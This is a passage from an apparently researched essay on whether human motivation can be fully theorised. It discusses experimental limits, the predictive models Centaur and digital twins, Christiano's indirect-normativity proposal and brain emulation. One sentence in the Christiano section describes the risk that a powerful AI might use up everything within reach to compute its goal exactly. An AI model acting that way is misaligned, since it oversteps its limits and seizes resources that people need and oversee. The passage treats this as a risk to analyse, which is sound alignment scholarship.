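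We can work out what it would take to test every combination. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make 1,048,576 combinations. In each one, suppose we want to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about what the repeated psychology studies found. By the usual convention, chance alone should produce a significant result no more than 5 per cent of the time, which gives the figure 1.96 in the formula below. We also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which gives 0.842. The number of people needed in each group is then:

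n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

Testing one treatment on one outcome takes 786 people across two groups, so repeating the test for all 1,048,576 combinations of conditions would take about 824 million people, roughly a tenth of everyone alive. Even if the suppers had no effect on anyone, about 52,000 of those tests would be significant by chance. With 33 conditions there are about 8.6 billion combinations, more than there are people, so no budget would be large enough to test them all.

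The best reply is that researchers don't need to test every combination of conditions if the conditions' effects simply add together. Suppose being sociable and having free evenings each raise the effect of the suppers by an amount that doesn't depend on the other conditions. Researchers then need to estimate only 21 numbers, one for the baseline effect and one for each condition, and they can use every participant to estimate all of them. If each condition divides the participants evenly and independently, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the effect takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of that size, or 3,144. Guarding against false positives across twenty tests would nearly double that to about 6,000, which is ordinary for a large study. Allowing every pair of conditions to interact adds 190 numbers, which is still manageable.

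A good theory of mechanism can make even more experiments unnecessary. An optician who understands how lenses bend light can prescribe glasses for eyes unlike any in a textbook. Berridge's experiments with salt-deprived rats suggest that some motivation is similarly orderly, since one rule can explain the rats' sudden interest in the lever without a separate experiment for every combination of learning and bodily need.

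Many conditions change what an event means to someone, so the effects of those conditions don't simply add up. An invitation to dinner from an old friend may delight Ruth. It would affect her differently if the friend had just asked to borrow money, and differently again if she owed the friend a favour. Cronbach's argument therefore rules out finding a complete account of motivation by testing every combination of conditions, but not finding one by understanding how people work. Nobody yet knows how much of human motivation is simple enough for the second approach to work.

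### One message standing for all messages

An experiment's result can depend on the particular materials it uses. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether kind messages cheer people up. She writes one kind message and one neutral message, and shows each to 1,000 people. But messages also differ in length, humour and style. Suppose these other differences typically change a reader's mood by 0.2 standard deviations, and that kindness has no effect. The kind message may still happen to be funnier. The researcher then has a 76 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, and may wrongly conclude that kindness affects mood. Showing each message to 10,000 people raises that chance to 92 per cent, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect any difference between these two particular messages.

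Tal Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that much of psychology has this weakness. Psychologists routinely treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but few do the same with their stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean their conclusions to cover others. Yarkoni thinks this can greatly increase false positives, and that it leads researchers to make sweeping claims that have little connection with what they measured. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes a similar worry from an earlier crisis in the field, when the psychologist Epstein doubted that even a repeatable result would survive minor changes in the stimuli.

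Researchers can largely fix the problem in this example by using many messages of each kind and allowing for the variation among them. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) also recommends varying as much of the experiment as possible, including the settings and tasks. The result is then closer to the effect of kindness in general than to its effect in one laboratory, but it is still an average, over situations as well as people. The paper acknowledges that variety can't solve the problem completely. Someone still has to decide which messages count as kind, and researchers studying whether company is good for people face a much larger version of that question.

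### Lives that nobody can assign

Researchers often mustn't assign the things that matter most to a life. No ethics committee would let them send half a group of newborn babies to neglectful parents, or forbid every second young musician to perform. More money wouldn't remove this moral limit, but the facts aren't unknowable, since a crueller society could run the experiments. Researchers can sometimes get part of the answer ethically. If a city has fewer nursery places than applicants and allocates them by lottery, they can compare the children who got in with those who didn't. They can't learn much about neglect this way, though, because the lottery assigns a benefit.

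Some goods would also change if researchers assigned them. A researcher can give Ruth a place at the supper club, but a person who sits with her only because of a coin toss isn't yet a friend. Similarly, preregistered experiments suggest that people are more likely to benefit from spending money on others when they have some say in whether or how to give. A trial can therefore test the effect of an opportunity to make friends, but to estimate the effect of friendship itself, researchers need further assumptions about how the people who took the opportunity differ from those who didn't.

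Even without these difficulties, no experiment could in principle measure how giving up the cello affected Owen. That effect is the difference between how his life has gone and how it would have gone if he had kept playing, and researchers can observe only the first. They could assign a thousand similar cellists at random to carry on or to stop, wait thirty years, and learn the average effect on people like Owen. By then the musical world would have changed, and the average might be a poor guide to the next generation. Any claim about the life Owen would have had if he had kept playing must still come from a theory, however many experiments support that theory.

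### People who read about themselves

People also react to what scientists say about them. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the looping effect. Experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. His first example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases attracted attention, and some psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. At first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists believed that early sexual abuse was the cause, and patients began to recover memories of it. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there would never be bars for people with multiple personalities, but by 1991 at least one existed, which he visited.

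Some of Hacking's examples concern diagnoses that are not disputed. He has no doubt that autistic children existed before doctors named autism in 1943. But he thinks people could not yet experience themselves as high-functioning autistic adults in 1950, and could by 2000. If a rare genetic anomaly causes most autism, researchers can study an anomaly that stays the same, even as the experience of living with autism keeps changing.

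*Much Ado About Things* (2021) reads Hacking as holding that such unstable kinds can't be the basis of a science of society. But in the lecture itself, he says that research on moving targets is no less objective. Psychologists had a similar debate in the 1970s, when Kenneth Gergen proposed treating their subject as a kind of history because its findings don't stay true. Barry Schlenker replied that Gergen was too pessimistic and misunderstood how science works. Hacking's examples support a milder conclusion than Gergen's, that a complete account of motivation would have to cover how people respond to learning about it.

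A forecast can come true even though everyone has read it. Suppose the supper club publishes a forecast of how many members will come, and members are less keen when they expect a crowd. If the forecast is a share p of the members, the share who come is 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 90 per cent brings only 45 per cent, but a forecast of 60 per cent brings exactly 60 per cent. There will always be some accurate forecast as long as a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in what people do.

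If Ruth resolves to do the opposite of whatever a scientist tells her she will do, no definite forecast she hears can be right. This is a limit in principle, but it applies only to forecasts announced to someone determined to defy them. The scientist could still write down a correct forecast and not show it to her.

Looping may affect flourishing more than it affects attendance at supper. Suppose Ruth reads that everybody needs close relationships. Evenings alone that used to seem quiet may start to seem like a symptom, and she may become unhappier. Later studies would then find stronger evidence for the need, partly because people had heard of it. Experimenters could test for this by randomly choosing who reads the theory first, but only while some people still haven't heard of it.

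## Does predicting human choices amount to understanding them?

Cronbach's conditions combine in too many ways to test each combination in a separate experiment. Researchers can instead record a very large number of choices made under many conditions and use machine learning to find patterns that also predict choices outside those records. The resulting predictive model forecasts what people will choose and may or may not explain why.

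### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Influential papers on how people gamble used to rely on a few dozen choices. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) recorded which gamble people chose in each of 9,831 pairs. Participants saw each gamble's possible payoffs and their probabilities. Each participant's earnings depended on one of their choices, picked at random, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

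An ordinary neural network can learn to predict such choices, but nobody can easily read a theory off it. Peterson and colleagues therefore fixed most of the formula in advance and had a network fill in the rest. Take a choice between a sure £3 and an 80 per cent chance of £4. The gamble's expected value is £3.20, yet many people prefer the sure £3. Expected utility theory can explain this by supposing that the fourth pound matters less to them than the first. The value of a gamble A is then

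V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ

where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ is its probability, and u is a curve showing how much each payoff matters. If u is the square root, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the sure £3 is worth 1.73. Theorists had proposed many curves for u. The network instead found the curve that best predicted people's choices. It resembled the theorists' curves but predicted better than any of them.

Peterson and colleagues then loosened the formula in stages. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, adds a second curve for probabilities, because people may treat a 5 per cent chance as if it were larger. In the loosest version, the network could use any pattern in the two gambles.

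| Model | What the computer learned | Pairs where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A curve for payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Curves for payoffs and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern in both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.15% |

The unconstrained network's success suggests that the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative. Prospect theory can't capture this, because it values each gamble separately. To find out what the theory was missing, the researchers looked at the pairs of gambles where it did worst. In some, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In others, people had to choose between a likely loss and great uncertainty.

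The mixture of theories was designed to handle both kinds. One of its two payoff curves gives extra weight to losses, and one of its two probability curves gives extra weight to small chances. The payoffs and probabilities on offer determine how much each curve counts. People can inspect all four curves, and the model predicts about as well as the unconstrained network.

It improves on expected utility theory, an idea almost 300 years old, by less than three percentage points on this measure. The percentages also describe majorities. When the researchers tuned the mixture to individuals, its average squared error was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory. Human-devised theories predicted better than the learned ones when there was only as much data as earlier studies had. Psychologists may have kept their theories simple partly because they had too little data to support complicated ones.

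### One model for 160 experiments

Two members of Peterson's team later joined a much broader project. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychological experiments, including the gambles, into plain English. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The team trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, further on this collection and called the result Centaur. Given the instructions for an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

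Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for older models designed for particular experiments. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the older models. Centaur did better in all but one experiment.

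The team also tried experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Older specialised model | Llama without the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| A familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| A choice of three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | No comparison | 1.92 |

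The third test is easier than it looks, because Psych-101 includes similar tasks with more than three options. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the older models were also at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but here they had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Even so, one system did well across tasks that used to need dozens of separate models.

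### What the critics found

Namazova and colleagues distinguish predicting someone's next choice from generating a whole series of realistic choices. Suppose a gambler plays one slot machine 54 times, decides it has gone cold, and plays the machine beside it 46 times. The rule "he will repeat his last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after his first, missing only the switch. But if we use the rule to simulate his evening, the simulated gambler never leaves the first machine.

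Centaur has a similar weakness. In one test, one option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. When Namazova and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama adapted more realistically, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. However, a simple learning formula, rather than people, produced the behaviour the models had to match.

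A second test used human data. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that, on the same task, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. The two teams compared different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Other critics doubt that Centaur uses the instructions as a participant would. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the older models. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes harsher tests on four tasks. With no instructions, Centaur still beat the older models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions told it always to answer J. When the researchers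 removed everything except the participants' choices, it beat them on two. The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their choices.

The J test is less damaging to Centaur than it sounds. The transcripts showed participants pressing other keys, so a good forecaster would ignore the instruction. Centaur also predicted choices better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions. But if it can outperform psychologists' models without a description of the task, then outperforming them is weak evidence that it has captured how people think about the task.

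Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. They add that even a model that passed these tests might not explain anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *Not Even Wrong*. A serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce even that pattern, since its method can fit almost any data with some regularity in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the training data may account for some of Centaur's success.

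Binz and colleagues checked whether Centaur was specific to humans. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35 per cent. This shows that the finished model is tuned to people, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, because the same training on the agent's choices would presumably have tuned the model to the agent.

The two sides disagree less about theory than the titles of these papers suggest. According to Orr and colleagues, an early draft described Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version is more cautious and describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step.

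### Imitating one person at a time

Centaur is trained on data from thousands of people, without identifying any of them. A digital twin, by contrast, is a language model that is given information about one person and is meant to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. On questions from a long-running American social survey, the twins reached a relative accuracy of 85 per cent.

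Relative accuracy accounts for people not always giving the same answer twice. If people repeated their earlier answers 80 per cent of the time and their twins matched their answers 68 per cent of the time, the relative accuracy would be 68 ÷ 80, or 85 per cent. A later project built twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' average accuracy was 72 per cent, and their relative accuracy was 88 per cent.

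For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited people from the later project to take part in 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, if the person's answer is 5 and the twin's is 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

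| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The person's age, sex, income and similar facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 for accuracy, so the twins' 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers about their personality, abilities and preferences were barely more accurate than twins given only basic facts about them. The extra answers did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, but only to 0.197, which means that differences between the twins account for about 4 per cent of the variance in people's answers.

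Accuracy and correlation can favour different models. Suppose Ruth, Leila and Owen rate a supper club 3, 4 and 5 out of 7. A model that predicts 4 for all three has an accuracy of 0.89, but we count its correlation as zero because its predictions don't vary. A model that predicts 5, 6 and 7 has an accuracy of 0.67 and a perfect correlation. The first model would be more useful for guessing Ruth's rating, and the second for deciding whom to invite.

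Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do fairly well on that measure by knowing only what people generally like. For example, if Ruth rates chocolate, holidays and dental work, such a model can predict which she will rate higher and lower without knowing anything about her. A precise theory has to be right about individuals, so the correlation across people is the harder and more relevant test.

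Familiar questions can also make twins look more accurate than they are. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the language model had read about the classic one. The twins' answers also tended to be too rational and too well informed, and they varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1. None of the other models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised the average correlation above 0.232, though later models may do better.

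### From a forecast to an explanation

Although a model like Centaur doesn't explain people's choices, psychologists can use it to find an explanation. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* includes an example in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings, and use the most reliable expert's rating to break a tie.
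2. They turned this suggestion into a formula and tested it. It fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, with a score of 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula was missing something predictable.
3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
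4. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it fits in a sentence.

Peterson and colleagues had used much the same method when they compared prospect theory with their unconstrained network. In both cases, the opaque model showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable and where the readable theory failed to predict it. Without such a model, psychologists could easily have dismissed the theory's remaining errors as noise. Orr and colleagues are right that Centaur itself contains no account of how people think, but they go too far in saying it leads away from one.

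The weighted average fits people's choices but doesn't show how they make them. A person might combine the two considerations each time, or use one on some occasions and the other on the rest. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that turning their model into an account of the mental process would take further human work. Binz and colleagues suggest studying Centaur's internal workings for ideas about how people process information, and testing those ideas in new experiments.

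### A gambler with no surprises

Suppose researchers improve on the "same again" rule until their program predicts every bet Dennis makes for a year, including each change of machine. They could still be wrong about why he plays. He may believe a machine is less likely to pay out just after a win. He may know the odds and enjoy the suspense, or he may feel driven to play and get hardly any pleasure from it. All these explanations could fit the same year of bets.

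The two explanations lead to different predictions about what Dennis would do if something changed. If the researchers explained that each spin is independent of the last, he might stop changing machines if he had misunderstood the odds, but he would keep doing it if he played for the suspense. If the program could also predict his behaviour after the lesson, the researchers could learn a good deal about his reasons by running it on hundreds of imaginary changes, which would be much quicker than trying them on Dennis. But the program would have to be right about situations unlike any in its records, where Centaur and the digital twins have been least reliable. According to the planner-reward result, even perfect forecasts for every situation would fit more than one account of what he wants.

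Suppose the researchers also establish that Dennis plays for the suspense. He makes 200 bets of £1 every Friday and the machines keep 5 per cent of his stakes, so an evening costs him about £10 on average. He says this is cheaper than going to the football. His wife thinks the arcade is a waste of his Fridays. The program can predict both opinions, but its accuracy is not evidence for either of them.

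Some choices are easier to judge. Peterson and colleagues' model includes a fixed probability that people will choose a gamble whose every outcome is worse than every outcome of the alternative. In the model, this is one more number, and we call the choice a mistake because we assume that people in such an experiment want more money. By the same assumption, every bet Dennis makes would be a mistake, since he loses money on average, but so would buying a cinema ticket.

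The reasons behind Dennis's bets do matter. If he felt driven to play, disliked it and wished he could stop, nearly everyone would say the arcade was bad for him, even though he would place the same bets and lose the same £10. Researchers who could only predict his bets would not know whether he enjoyed playing or felt driven to it. If they also understood his reasons, they would know, but they would still need a view about how much an evening of suspense is worth to a man who enjoys it.

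## Would a complete theory make emulating humans unnecessary?

Researchers who want to know how much an evening of suspense is worth to Dennis might let him decide. He has never had long to think about it, but an emulated Dennis could have centuries, and any book or calculation he asked for. The researchers could then adopt his conclusion. If a complete account of motivation would give them the same conclusion, they would have no reason to emulate him.

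### Christiano's construction

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a precise goal for a powerful AI. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find the right values instead of telling it what they are. If the chosen person is Ruth, the construction goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers record a large amount of data about Ruth, such as scans of her brain.
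2. They define a model of her as the simplest one that fits the data. They don't have to find this model, only to describe it well enough to single it out.
3. They describe an imaginary setting in which the modelled Ruth has a computer of unlimited power and as much time as she wants.
4. Ruth eventually outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

The number produced in the imaginary room can depend on the real world, because Ruth could use her computer to simulate the AI and the world it acts in, then base the number on how well she thinks that world is going. An AI with the goal of making the number high would then have to act in ways she would approve of. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exactly defined but hard to calculate.

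Christiano set things up this way because he thought people faced a threat of catastrophe and should concentrate on avoiding it, leaving the philosophy to someone with more time. A hedonist and a perfectionist could also both accept the construction, each expecting Ruth to eventually agree with them. A questioner in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* liked this neutrality and worried that Ku's program assumed more about the nature of ethics. Christiano did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, his was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

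### Does this skip the real work?

Porter complained in *extrapolating values without outsourcing* that Christiano had only formalised how to hand the problem to simulated people. One commenter compared the proposal to fighting global warming by first building a city on the moon for the researchers to work in, but conceded that the proposal might make sense for a team that had almost run out of time but somehow had enormous computing power.

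Supporters replied that no simulated people have to exist, because the AI can reason about what the process would produce without running it. We can be confident that Ruth would give a low score to a world full of torture without simulating her, and an AI as clever as we are could presumably work that out too. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano applies the same approach to judging actions, and adds that an AI can behave sensibly while it is still uncertain about the result of the reflection. One risk is that the AI might not accept this uncertainty and might try to calculate the score exactly, using up everything within reach to build the computers.

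Another critic doubted that the AI could infer even the point about torture. Suppose the definition contains a hash of Ruth's brain scans instead of the scans themselves. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a file but infeasible to turn back into the file. In principle the definition still picks out Ruth, because an unlimited search through all possible scans would find hers. We would still expect her to oppose torture, since we know the scans came from a human. An AI with only the hash could not work this out from the definition. So our confidence about Ruth comes from our knowledge of people, which the AI might lack. Supporters suggested that the AI could learn by watching people or asking them. The critic wondered what it would ask, since nobody has a formal definition of torture.

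A complete account of motivation would largely answer this objection and make Christiano's construction more practical, because an AI that had it would know how someone with Ruth's history and temperament thinks. Porter is right that describing a process of reflection is different from doing the philosophy, but his own plan also leaves philosophy to be done when researchers correct human decisions by human standards.

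### Alone with an unlimited computer

Ruth might not reflect well in the imaginary room. One reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer a single moral question. He might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and an accurate model of him would do the same. Christiano answered that the person in the room could use the computer to create a pleasant environment and some company, either by copying herself or by reconstructing other people from simulations of worlds like Earth.

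Before she starts on the philosophy, Ruth would have to create a society, keep its members working, and prevent their values and her own from drifting for as long as the work took. One critic thought this far too hard for one person. Small early choices about her surroundings could change every later one, and if she first made herself an attractive companion, she might never get to the question. To simulate Earth she would have to recreate its suffering, which a decent person might refuse to do. She would also soon realise that she was living in a thought experiment. Christiano admitted that if he discovered this about himself, he would probably change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another reader feared that the modelled person might become an egoist and direct the AI to serve her instead of the people outside.

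The design of the room and the model may also affect the conclusion. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, so a modeller might leave it out. But the capacity for hunger also seems to help people sympathise with others. Someone has to decide whether to include it and how long the reflection should last. The essay argues that Christiano has hidden value judgements like these inside technical decisions. This objection would have little force if every reasonable design led to the same answer. The essay considers that possibility, comparing the correct values to a beacon that any traveller would eventually notice, but finds it too uncertain to bet the future on.

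Christiano later dropped the imaginary room. In a newer version, the AI protects real people while they think, and its goal depends on what they would conclude in something like ordinary life. Each person judges only their own future, and can leave further questions to someone slightly later and wiser. He made the change mainly because an AI might be unable to reason about the old definition, but also because he was concerned that people in a setting as strange as the room might reach bad conclusions. The new version depends on predicting what people would say in futures that may never happen, and a complete account of motivation would be well suited to making those predictions.

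### Defining, finding out and checking

In Christiano's construction, the emulation helps define what is good. People could also use an emulation to find out what is good, or to check an answer they already have. A complete theory might replace emulation for some of these purposes but not others.

Defining flourishing doesn't require anyone to run an emulation. The theory could describe Ruth better than "the simplest model that fits her scans" does, so it could replace the model in the definition. But somebody would still have to choose the person, the setting and the length of the reflection, and the usual objections to idealised desires would still apply. For example, if pleasure is the only thing that is good for people, a definition based on what Ruth would conclude is wrong unless she would conclude that too.

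Suppose the theory predicts that after ten years of undisturbed thought Ruth would choose to see more of her friends. Nobody would need to check this if the theory were true and complete, but people would need evidence that it was complete. They could test its predictions about next week on the living Ruth, but they couldn't give her ten undisturbed years. They could run that test on an emulation of her. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions a possible use of this kind, as a "ground-truth" for human values, though the paper is about the near future of AI.

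An emulation could test the theory only if it were built independently of it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. A language model trained on Ruth's diary would be a simulation by this definition. Asked about a childhood holiday that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would remember the holiday or say that it couldn't. Researchers who built an emulation from Ruth's brain cells would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as researchers who had theorised about her emotions and reasoning, so if the emulation and the theory agreed, that would be good evidence for both. An emulation built using the theory would repeat the theory's errors.

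There may be an easier check, because some answers are much harder to find than to confirm. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes only a few seconds. If the theory also predicted the argument that would eventually persuade Ruth, researchers could show it to the living Ruth. If she found it convincing, they would have some evidence for the prediction. If she didn't, the prediction might be wrong, or she might need the ten years to appreciate the argument. Neither check would show that the conclusion was correct, only that Ruth would reach it.

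*Finding out* is where emulation seems hardest to replace.

### Deriving ten years of thought

Suppose the best life for Ruth is whatever she would choose after ten years of reflection. The best argument that a complete theory could not replace an emulation then runs:

1. The theory says how each state of Ruth's mind, together with her surroundings, leads to the next.
2. What she thinks in the tenth year depends on what she thought in the nine before it.
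3. So to derive her final choice, someone has to work through the intervening states in order.
4. An emulation would work through the same states.
5. So the derivation takes about as many steps as the emulation.

If this is right, the theory provides instructions for emulating Ruth and not an alternative to it. The third line is the doubtful one, because later states can depend on earlier ones without anyone having to go through them all. We can see both possibilities in a cellular automaton, a row of squares that change colour according to a fixed rule. In one automaton, a white square turns black if the square to its right is black, a black square turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other square stays as it is. Starting from a single black square, the first few steps are:

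| Steps taken | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□□■ |
| 1 | □□□□■■ |
| 2 | □□□■■■ |
| 3 | □□■■□■ |
| 4 | □■■■■■ |
| 5 | ■■□□□■ |

The rule is a complete theory of this little world, and it fits in one sentence. But Matthew Cook proved that, from a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A quick way to find any distant row would therefore also be a quick way to find the result of any program, and computer scientists have proved that some computations have no such shortcut. So for some starting rows, even someone who knows the rule perfectly has to do something close to running it to find a distant row.

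Yet we can prove some things about the pattern in the table without running it. The white squares to the right of the start never have a black square on their right, so they stay white forever. On the left, the white square next to the pattern turns black at every step, so after a million steps the pattern will reach exactly a million squares to the left of where it began.

Other rules have much better shortcuts. Suppose a square becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black, and white otherwise. A single black square grows into an elaborate pattern of triangles, but after 1,024 steps exactly two squares are black, each 1,024 places from the start. We can show this with a little algebra, without computing the steps in between.

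Some features of human reflection are presumably easy to prove, such as that Ruth would never come to favour torturing her friends. Predicting whether she would choose two dinners a month or four is harder, and may require emulating her reflection step by step. But if her thinking tends to settle in the same place wherever it starts, the theory could predict her final choice without emulating the steps.

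Ruth's reflection might also be so sensitive that tiny differences in the state of her brain grow. If their effects doubled every week, they would be more than a billion times larger after thirty weeks. A short derivation would then be hopeless, but an emulation would be little better unless the scan was almost perfect, because it would show what somebody extremely like Ruth might conclude. Emulation therefore has a clear advantage only if reflection is too intricate for shortcuts but stable enough that errors in the scan don't change its conclusion, and nobody knows whether it is.

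People can often act well without the exact answer. Suppose the theory gives a 70 per cent chance that Ruth would choose to see more of her friends. Seeing them more would make her life 3 points better if she would choose it, and 2 points worse if she wouldn't. If she makes the change now, her expected gain is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 points. If she first learned the answer from an emulation, she would make the change only when it was right, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. The emulation would add at most 0.6 of a point, and probably less, since she could arrange a few dinners and see how they went. An AI making irreversible decisions for everyone would have much more to gain from being sure.

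### Could a derivation suffer?

An emulated Ruth might have feelings. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and ethics out of their report, but anyone using emulations to study flourishing would have to consider them. If the emulation is conscious, it lives through all ten years of reflection, including about 520 Sunday evenings. Running a thousand versions to see whether they agree would multiply that by a thousand. Researchers who wanted to know how bad loneliness is for Ruth could create far more loneliness than she will ever feel. Ruth could agree to all this in advance, and each emulation would remember agreeing, but it might change its mind within the first week.

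Deriving Ruth's conclusions from the theory wouldn't necessarily avoid the risk of suffering. Describing pain doesn't cause it, but an emulation is also a computer updating numbers according to rules. If a derivation goes through all the same states in the same order, with each one producing the next, calling it a proof doesn't seem to make a moral difference. Both could suffer if a mind consists in the right pattern of causes and effects, and neither could if feeling requires living cells.

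A derivation is less likely to cause suffering if it leaves out details. We can prove that the automaton's pattern reaches a million squares to the left without computing the squares in between, and we might similarly prove that Ruth would reject torture without simulating any of her Sundays. Some derivations fall between such a proof and a full emulation, such as one that represents an evening as "three hours, low mood". I don't know how much detail a derivation can include before it contains someone who could suffer. Shortcuts that save computing time also seem likely to reduce this risk, so researchers have a reason to look for them even if they could build the emulation.

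### How close is anyone to emulating a person?

Researchers can't yet emulate a human brain. To emulate any brain, they need to record its activity, map its wiring and build a working model from the results. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in a young zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, and they last minutes or hours.

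Mapping has gone faster. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit flies, and models based on them have predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In mice, the largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The largest human map covers about the same volume, less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

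Costs have fallen too, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 each, mapping a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking by people another $7–21 billion. AI has since made the checking much cheaper. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing the images of one human brain would take at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

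Supercomputers have already run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations use simplified neurons and don't reproduce any particular person's brain, so they couldn't show what Ruth or anyone else would conclude. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists now regard human emulation as a matter of time, but that it is probably a few decades away. Porter's expectation that non-human AI would come first looks sound.

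Emulating humans may itself require better theory first. Researchers can preserve and map a dead brain, but they have no prospect of recording every neuron in a living human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and apply this to maps of larger brains. They also say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. But a theory of how brain cells work might solve both problems without explaining why Ruth wants company.

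### Copying drives instead of people

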